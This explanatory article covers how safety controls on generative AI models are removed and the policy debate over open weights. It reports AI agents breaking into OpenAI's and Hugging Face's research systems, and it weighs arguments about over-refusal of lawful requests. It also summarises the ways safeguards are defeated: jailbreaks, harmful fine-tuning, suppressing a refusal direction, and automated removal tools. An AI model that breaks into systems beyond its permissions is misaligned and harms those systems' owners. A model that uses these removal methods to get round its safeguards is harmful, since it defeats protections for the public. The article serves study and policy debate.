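# Removing safety controls from generative AI models, and the spread of unrestricted private models

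## Safety controls on generative models, and the ways they are removed

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, video or computer code on request. Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, such as explaining how to make explosives at home, and the companies that run chatbots for the public add filters and watch for customers who ask anyway. Some users get past these controls by wording a request cleverly. Others download a model that its developer has published, alter it so that it no longer declines such requests, and share the altered copy with anyone who wants it. People can then run that copy on private computers, where the developer cannot see how they use it or take it back.

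### Controls inside the model and controls around it

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. In *Catching up on the weird world of LLMs* (large language models), the programmer Simon Willison (2023) showed an audience a 4.2-gigabyte model file on his laptop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections, in which each weight is the strength of one connection. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine, though a model has billions of them and they are unlabelled. The weights determine the model's behaviour, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model and can change what it does by changing the numbers.

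Developers set a model's weights in two main stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous collection of text or images through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to respond to users. Post-training turns it into something like an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make well-rated answers more likely. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

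Refusal behavior is stored in a model's weights, so a downloaded model still refuses requests when it runs on a laptop with no internet connection. For the same reason, anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. Refusal training does not usually remove knowledge, so a model that declines to explain a chemical synthesis may still contain all the relevant chemistry.

External safeguards are controls outside the model. The most familiar is the classifier, a smaller automated system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Others include monitoring, identity checks and account bans. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or programming interface. Its users face these controls as well as the refusals in the weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to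 download, run and change. People who run one face only the refusals. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the classifier.

Inference providers are an in-between case. These companies run models, often other developers' open-weight models, for paying customers. They can put filters and account checks around an open-weight model, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do around their own models, but the model also runs without these safeguards.

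### Three ways the controls fail

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, without changing its weights. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and can be used repeatedly. Jailbreaks persist because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and users keep finding new jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

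The provider of a hosted model has an advantage over people who try to jailbreak it. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so it can log requests, look for patterns and close accounts. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can change the model or the filters for all users at once. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), distinguishes jailbreaking from altering weights on this basis, because a provider may patch a jailbreak, while an altered model works without restrictions by design.

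The second route is fine-tuning, which some providers sell as a service. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, and businesses use it to adapt a general model to their own work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works with a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets access to the customised model but not its weights. Training on the wrong examples removes the model's refusals.

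Here too the provider can notice, because it has both the training examples and the finished model. It can screen the examples, test the model, and withdraw it if it fails. Screening alone is not enough, because Qi and colleagues found that examples with nothing openly toxic in them could have the same effect. Developers can also do this damage unintentionally, since ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals in the same experiments, though to a lesser extent. The researchers describe a hypothetical chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original safety training and never check whether it survived the fine-tuning.

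In the third route, someone downloads an open-weight model and alters its weights by fine-tuning, editing them directly or merging the model with another. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safeguards, whether deliberate or accidental, so the school chatbot is also an example. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes while the model stays useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names it as a key goal for open-weight models. An unrestricted model, which its makers often call "uncensored", is one that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely or never refuses requests.

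When someone alters a downloaded model, only that person is sure to know about it. The developer has no logs to check and no account to close, and it cannot repair the copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Hosting platforms, the websites where people share models, can delete an altered copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for motivated users, who can find the file elsewhere or may already have it.

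| Route | What changes | Who can notice | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a hosted model | The conversation; the weights stay as they were | The provider, through classifiers and monitoring | The provider, for all users at once |
| A customer misuses a fine-tuning service | The weights of a customised copy, which the provider holds | The provider, by screening the examples and testing the result | The provider, by withdrawing or retraining the copy |
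| Someone alters a downloaded model | The weights of a private copy | The person who alters it, and others only if that person shares it | Nobody, for copies already made; platforms can delete public ones |

Stealing the weights of a hosted model would move it from the top of this table to the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

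Published prices from 2023 do not show that safety controls are cheaper to remove from models with open weights. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 removing them from a hosted model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, had a budget of just under $200 for an open-weight model. The models differed in size and the comparison is rough, but it does not support the claim in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, that removal is "far cheaper" with open weights. The proposal's claim that removal is irreversible once weights are public is better supported. OpenAI, by contrast, could fix the vulnerability in its hosted service, and Qi and colleagues told the company about it before they published.

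### Why nearly all unrestricted models are altered copies

Someone who wants an unrestricted model has little reason to build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and takes data, chips and specialist staff that few organisations have. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of an existing 70-billion-weight model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat, on a single graphics processor. Llama 2-Chat cost far less to train than today's leading systems, so today's development costs are not a fair comparison. But Willison put the computing cost of training a really large model in the year of their experiment at millions of dollars, which is still at least ten thousand times what it cost to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training.

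A model can keep most of its abilities after its safety controls are removed. The version that Lermen and colleagues produced maintained its performance on two tests of general ability. However, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, warns that removing the controls from the largest models may not work and in many cases makes the model worse.

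Surveys of the models in circulation also suggest that unrestricted models are usually made by modifying public ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more than 11,000 unrestricted language models that people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing other models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced all but a few per cent of the models in its collection to a public family, with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each accounting for roughly three in ten. Both surveys set out to find modified models, however, and would probably have missed one trained from scratch. The cost of training from scratch is stronger evidence, and it also means that the makers of unrestricted models depend on what the large developers choose to publish.

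### Image models

Like language models, image generators have weights, filters and fine-tuning, but most do not produce text, so they are less able to refuse requests. Developers rely more on filters that check the request or the finished picture, and on leaving material out of the training data. A model trained without nude photographs, for instance, is less able to produce sexual images of real people. The filters on a downloaded image model are as easy to disable as those on a language model. Omissions from the training data are harder to undo, because someone has to give the model an ability it lacks, whereas removing a refusal only releases an ability it already has.

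*Uncensored AI in the Wild* leaves image models out of its survey partly because they tend to have far fewer weights than language models, and because people run and alter them at home much more often. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### A short history, 2023 to 2025

The models of 2023 and 2024 are obsolete, but researchers' measurements of them still show how removing safety controls went from a hobbyist's project to a routine task.

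Unrestricted chatbots drew wide attention in mid-2023. On July 3, The New York Times published a report by Stuart A. Thompson on chatbots that independent programmers and volunteers had built without the usual guardrails; the First Amendment Coalition summarised it. An argument about free speech began immediately. One of the developers wrote, "This is about ownership and control," as quoted in Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023).

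Criminal chatbots appeared on underground forums in the same months, from about June 2023 according to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*. Trend Micro suspects that some were only a jailbroken ChatGPT under a new name. Krebs on Security (2023) profiled one service that August. Licences cost between 500 and 5,000 euros, and about 200 customers had paid. The developer declined to discuss where his models came from, but said the service had run on GPT-J 6B, an existing public model, since its launch. By the time of the interview he had begun adding his own restrictions, including on ransomware and financial crime.

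In October 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would respond to nearly any harmful instruction after fine-tuning on only ten examples. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from one to five. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train models to refuse. In the same month Lermen and colleagues reported that they had cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2-Chat model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests.

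A partial explanation came in June 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Andy Arditi and colleagues. As a language model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. The researchers found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on one small component of that state. Suppressing the component largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

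Later work has corrected the 2024 finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct component for each, with the safety-related ones close together. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of components that can produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. These results give little support to the idea that refusal is bound up with the rest of what a model knows. If anything, Zhao's result suggests that refusal is easier to separate from that knowledge than the 2024 finding implied.

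Applying such findings required knowing how models work internally until November 2025, when a freely available tool automated the process. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October, but attributed more than half of November's new unrestricted models to it. An AI classifier produced these figures in a single pass and nobody checked them by hand, though the increase is too large to be explained by misclassification. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a 2026 report carried by Michigan Public that anybody with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do what had been a senior data scientist's job.

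### What a removable refusal is worth

The Combating Terrorism Center distinguishes a model's capability, the most help it could give, from its disposition, the help it will give when asked. Refusal training changes disposition. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, this rate averaged 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones.

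A high compliance rate does not by itself make a model dangerous, since its answers can be wrong or no better than what a search engine would find. Uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary sources in similar time, is harder to establish than compliance. A decision about release also involves marginal risk, the extra risk that releasing the model adds given existing tools and defences. A model with its refusals removed might score very high on compliance but add almost no uplift or marginal risk, though it might add a great deal if the underlying model is capable enough.

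The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Skill is already less of a barrier, because automation has taken most of the difficulty out of removal and people can download copies that others have altered. Lack of incentive remains more relevant, since refusals in an open-weight model may still stop a person who acts on impulse or has never heard that altered copies exist.

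People who accept these facts still disagree about what to do. Some think developers should not release the weights of dangerous models, because a provider can fix only the models it still controls. Others see refusals as the developer's default setting, which anyone who owns a copy is entitled to change. Still others would publish weights, but only after stronger safety work than refusal training. Their disagreement is about what refusal training is worth if the person it is meant to stop can remove it.

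## The case for keeping dangerous models behind a provider's controls

Some people argue that refusal training is worth very little once a model's weights are public, and that the controls worth having are the ones around a hosted model. A provider can monitor, repair and withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of danger.

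Few people dispute the premises, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A printed book, like a released model, cannot be taken back, and hardly anyone considers that a reason not to print it. The argument also depends on how dangerous a model must be to justify keeping its weights private, and on whether doing so prevents the danger.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also accept that the risk is irreversible, although they look for a path between open and closed models.

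AISI does not oppose open weights. People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing. AISI's Model Transparency team also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. AISI counts permanence as a benefit too, since no provider can change or retire a model that someone has come to depend on. But permanence also makes misuse irreversible, because nobody can take the model away from any user, whether a hospital or a criminal gang.

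Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which matters most when developers are unsure what the model can do. A company that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall published weights if it later discovers a dangerous ability. OpenAI discovered such an ability in 2026, when a group of its AI agents broke into the company's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, admits that the company had underestimated its models' real-world abilities. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a reporter's note that OpenAI has permanently deactivated the model, which it could not have done to downloaded copies. But the incident is an awkward example for supporters of provider control, because keeping the model closed did not prevent the break-in.

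### How much danger is too much

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, is a rare attempt to quantify the danger. The author estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if such models existed only behind good safeguards.

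Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. The author puts COVID's toll at about 30 million and guesses that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, the estimate holds only if the increase is about three times that large or some pandemics are much worse than COVID. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million gives annual damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the author doubts that publishing the weights instead of hosting the model brings ordinary benefits that large.

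The essay still does not oppose publication. Its author worries most about AI systems escaping human control, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights help outside researchers reduce it. On those numbers, even a modest contribution to safety research could outweigh the deaths. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish the small models and keep the large ones private with little loss to research. The author agreed that the size of the benefit was uncertain.

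The essay sets a higher threshold. It says publication will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. So two people can agree that some models are too dangerous to publish and still disagree about every existing model.

In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei, the AI company's chief executive, proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

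### Time for defenders to prepare

The most practical argument for this view comes from computer security. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers exploit them, but it also helps the software's owners repair them, so the owners benefit if they can use it first. AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

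Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to selected organisations but not to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

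The announcement's stated reason was that Anthropic expected other models to match Mythos Preview's abilities before long, perhaps in the hands of people with no commitment to using them safely. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comparison from the company's tests. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

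Willison thought the caution was justified in this case, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He also checked an Anthropic researcher's account of a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found what looked like the fix, dated March 25, in code of about that age. The developers had fixed the flaw before the public heard of the model.

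Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, but repairs generally lagged behind discovery. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%. Most of the flaws were not working attacks, so the unpatched 94% overstates the danger. Still, the benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws maintainers fix during it, and many maintainers were already overstretched. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg of the open-source project curl, who was spending hours a day on security reports even before Anthropic's announcement.

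The head start was also short. On September 29, less than six months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They had easily bypassed the safeguards of one, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The timing was in line with the lag of four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open models.

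OpenAI has adopted the same reasoning. Brockman says that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* refers to a "limited window" for strengthening defences. A column in Lawfare accepts the need to prepare but calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Supporters of restricted access can accept that bad actors will eventually get these models, since the preparation-time argument only requires restrictions to delay them.

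### Publish later, or not at all

In the weak form of this view, a developer can give defenders time by delaying publication of a model's weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It gave selected security partners access and spent two weeks testing and strengthening the model's controls before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of security exploits. Two weeks is short compared with the repair times in Project Glasswing, where most of the disclosed open-source flaws were still unpatched seven weeks after the project was announced.

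The strong version of this case is that developers should never publish the weights of dangerous models. Mowshowitz titles his discussion "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He allows that someone might think releasing the weights is worthwhile despite the danger, and concedes that the level at which models become too dangerous has proved higher than he expected. But he does not think defenders can keep up indefinitely by fixing the specific weaknesses they foresee.

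Keeping a dangerous model behind a provider's controls for several months would greatly help a browser maker, since a software company can send out a patch in days. It would hardly help a health ministry if Amodei is right about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

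Few people openly campaign for the strong form of this position. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks who is leading the side against open weights and answers, "Nobody's admitted to it." Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. The essay finds his position ambiguous because he praises open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. The ambiguity is real, because if regulators required a model to stay safe after tampering and no developer could do so, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Amodei replies that nobody should assume the result in advance, and points to new training methods that might make open weights safer.

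Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview fits neither form exactly. The company restricted who could use a hosted model, and said it aimed to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards. Access to the strongest ones is still restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the earlier Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations, though since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

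### Who gains from the restriction

Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so a rule against publishing the most capable weights would hurt its competitors. It charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received, though its credits covered use during the preview. People who download an open-weight model pay the developer nothing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic, then heading for a stock-market listing, was the only leading AI lab that had declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open weights.

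Amodei acknowledges that barring US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition. He says that has never been his goal, and that a ban would not work anyway because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses. His motives are hard to judge from outside, but the argument does not depend on them. AISI, which has no models to sell, accepts the same premises. Anthropic's commercial interest is less a reason to reject the argument than to doubt the company's judgement about which models are too dangerous, and to want someone else to run the tests.

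### The charge that it concentrates power

Only someone who holds an AI model's weights really owns it, and everyone else uses it on terms that a company sets. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the alternatives as living like "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Project Glasswing gives some support to this worry, since a private company decided whose software would get the head start. Governments can use the same controls. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 model worldwide after a US export-control order, while protesting that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web likened that argument to the open-weights letter's case against restrictions.

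Mowshowitz replies that publishing dangerous models would leave people less free. He thinks no government will tolerate anyone being able to run a sufficiently dangerous model at home. Once copies are out, governments could control them only by watching the people who might have one, which would mean mass surveillance at best and dictatorship at worst. On his account, withholding the weights restricts only a few developers.

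A company that publishes a dangerous model is also exercising power, since the people who would bear the risk have no say in the decision. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* calls it "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish a model that might help amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, has made the decision. Mowshowitz points out that a developer can let outside researchers study a model's internal workings without putting the weights online, though the weights might still leak.

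The surveillance argument assumes that governments will eventually clamp down, but people who share that expectation can reach the opposite conclusion. *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects the clampdown to follow the first serious hacking or a small biological attack, and so sees little need to put political effort into restrictions now. It acknowledges the risk that AI could improve so fast that no small attack comes before a large one. Waiting is even riskier because a ban after the first attack would do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

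These replies also leave providers with a great deal of power. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but it would not give users any control over a hosted model.

### What would have to be true

The case for keeping dangerous models behind a provider's controls relies on these factual claims:

- Safeguards on hosted models stop most determined attackers, and providers notice and repair the failures.
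- Providers can keep thieves from taking the weights.
- Developers cannot make safeguards that survive tampering once the weights are public.
- Unrestricted copies of the most capable models would give attackers substantial uplift beyond the tools they already have, and some attackers would use it.
- Tests before release can identify the models that are too dangerous to publish.
- Open models trail the best hosted ones by long enough for defenders to repair flaws as well as find them.
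- Nobody can take enough copies out of circulation after publication to undo the harm.
- Enough developers, in China as well as the United States, would hold back their weights for one company's restraint to make a difference.
- For the strong form, there are dangers against which defenders could not prepare adequately even after a long delay.

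## The case for letting people modify open models freely

People who oppose restrictions on open-weight models make two separate arguments. The first is that whoever runs a model should decide what it refuses. The second is that publishing a model, even one whose refusals anyone can remove, adds little danger to a world that already has search engines, spam and older models. A novelist who is tired of refusals may have no opinion about the danger, and a researcher who thinks the danger is small may still prefer chatbots that refuse. Proof of serious harm would defeat the second argument but not the first, though it would mean accepting more harm in exchange for the freedom to decide.

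### Whose refusals they are

Eric Hartford, a developer, wrote about "ownership and control" in *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay on why he makes unrestricted models. He begins by explaining why open models of that time refused requests. Developers had trained many of them on answers written by ChatGPT, including refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. A person who downloaded one got OpenAI's rules without ever having dealt with OpenAI. Hartford thought these rules broadly followed American law and popular culture, with a liberal slant, but this is his observation and he gives no measurements.

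He wants models without those rules for four reasons. Every culture and political faction deserves its own model, since no single set of values is the correct one. Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and his car do. And anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs to start from one that follows instructions and has no values built in.

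The argument from cultural differences supports models with different refusals better than it supports models with none. A religious group that built its own chatbot would probably want it to decline some requests that ChatGPT accepts. Hartford would reply that such a group could start with an unrestricted model and add its own refusals. That is fair, but anyone who downloads the model can also use it without adding any.

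*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a more cautious version of the same case. The developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable. As people come to rely on models for information and communication, that decision affects many people who had no part in it. Open weights let other developers decide differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool that automatically removes refusals from models, told NPR in the interview carried by Michigan Public that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

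Hartford's comparison with a toaster is weak because a toaster cannot hurt a stranger in another city. Hartford also mentions knives, cars and lighters, and says users are responsible for what they do with a model's answers, just as they are for how they use those objects. But drivers need licences, and holding people responsible afterwards works only if someone can find the culprit and the culprit can make amends. It works badly for sexual images posted anonymously, because the culprit is hard to find, and it does not work for a pandemic, because nobody could make amends for one.

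Hartford himself calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. He also thinks the knowledge is legal and that curiosity about bombs is very different from building one. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to public chatbots too. If a public chatbot's refusals do some good by keeping bomb-making instructions from the wrong people, an unrestricted model that those people can download undoes some of that good.

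Weidmann compares AI to a search engine, a tool that criminals, like everyone else, will use to find and process information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, describes demonstrations in which some altered models responded to the idea of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which a search engine does not do. Hunter worries more about this encouragement than about the information, particularly when the user has no other social contact. Demonstrations cannot show how often this happens or whether it changes what anyone does, but they do suggest that a model without refusals is not necessarily neutral.

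### Lawful work that refusals block

Some legitimate work requires a model to produce content that most people would not want it to produce. Hartford gives the example of fiction, where an evil character may have to do evil things. Noam Schwartz, of the security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who in 2022 used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech; most closed models would have suppressed the results.

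Wrongful refusals are hard to eliminate because lawful and unlawful requests can be identical. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in software may plan to repair or exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a provider trying to block attackers has to tell the two apart, often from the request alone.

When few requests come from attackers, a safety filter can block many more lawful requests than harmful ones. Suppose a classifier inspects 10,000 requests about software flaws, of which 10 come from attackers, and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It will block about 100 lawful requests and at most 10 harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and the balance depends heavily on the real rate of wrongful blocks. Michigan Public mentions users who complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests, but we can't tell from complaints how often this happens. Even a known rate wouldn't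 settle whether the filter is worthwhile, since stopping one very damaging attack may justify delaying a hundred programmers.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that tight restrictions do too much harm in computer security because they fall mostly on defenders. Serious attackers are unlikely to depend on hosted models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. Saxe would make the strongest security abilities widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and would publish more open weights.

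A provider can answer much of this by checking who its users are. Anthropic offers levels of access for security professionals so that it can relax its controls for people with a good reason to need it. If vetting works, the blocked researcher has a case for better vetting, not for an unrestricted model that everyone can download. But vetting suits a security firm much better than a novelist or a merely curious student. It also leaves the company deciding who counts as a professional, which is what Hartford and Weidmann object to.

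### How to measure added danger

The marginal-risk argument concerns how much risk open models add beyond closed models and older technology, and it does not depend on anyone's right to an unrestricted model. Kapoor and colleagues divide the question into six steps. Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, illustrates the steps.

1. Identify the threat. A criminal uses an open-weight model to write emails tailored to particular victims. The analysis should specify who the criminal is, because a lone scammer and a state agency have different resources and methods.
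2. Describe the risk without open models. Scammers were sending tailored emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages, and operating systems have filters of their own.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Fluent AI-written emails are not enough, because a filter may catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Evidence would have to show that more messages get through, or that more people fall for them. If the comparison is with a hosted model, the analyst also has to check whether its safeguards would really have stopped the scammer.
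5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They can use language models too, for instance to build better detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models may become cheaper to run, or scammers may adapt faster than the filters do.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different dangers and found six of the analyses incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of AI-written phishing by Hazell did not address existing defences, evidence of added risk or its own uncertainties. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

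Events since then give the sceptics some support on phishing. Saxe notes that AI systems capable of this kind of deception have been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a count of victims. Email filters also don't stop cloned voices on the telephone, which Kapoor and colleagues treat as a separate threat.

The same steps can count against open models. Fake sexual images of real people were being made years before the current generation of image models, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But open image models let people with no skill make such images of a specific person, and many run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that defending against it would be hard. They thought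 it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of general image models, but they supported a crackdown on versions tailored to making these images.

In 2024, they judged the marginal risk from software flaws to be low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. In their sixth step, though, they acknowledged assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An open-weight model with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview puts both assumptions in doubt, so the 2024 conclusion is no longer much use for deciding about the newest models, even if the method is still useful.

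### What the framework leaves out

Marginal risk depends on what a release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compare a world with open models to one without them, but a developer defending a single release can compare it with the models already online. If ten releases each add a little risk, each may seem acceptable by that comparison while the total becomes large. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, the next developer can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk.

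It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof. In 2024 there was too little evidence to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, so the risk had not been shown to be low. People who emphasise that publication is irreversible will want proof of safety before release, while people who emphasise the benefits will want proof of harm before any restriction. The framework cannot settle which standard to apply. The paper that proposes it acknowledges that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

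The fifth step is the most vulnerable. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that nearly all of Amodei's proposed defences against AI misuse assume bad actors will not have the weights. Spam filters work even if the scammer has a model at home, but account bans and monitoring do not. Saxe, who favours open release, concedes that attackers can make open models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and then training the models further for attack.

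### Lambert's test

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited his argument from a few weeks earlier, in "The cyber risk discourse is broken", that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he could find little public evidence that much had changed. From this he reasoned that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world "would have been more or less fine".

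A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", came next, followed by news that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert largely stood by his claim, but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was an understatement for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He doubts that public infrastructure will collapse, and he sees the strain on the people who respond to attacks as a sign that the system is working.

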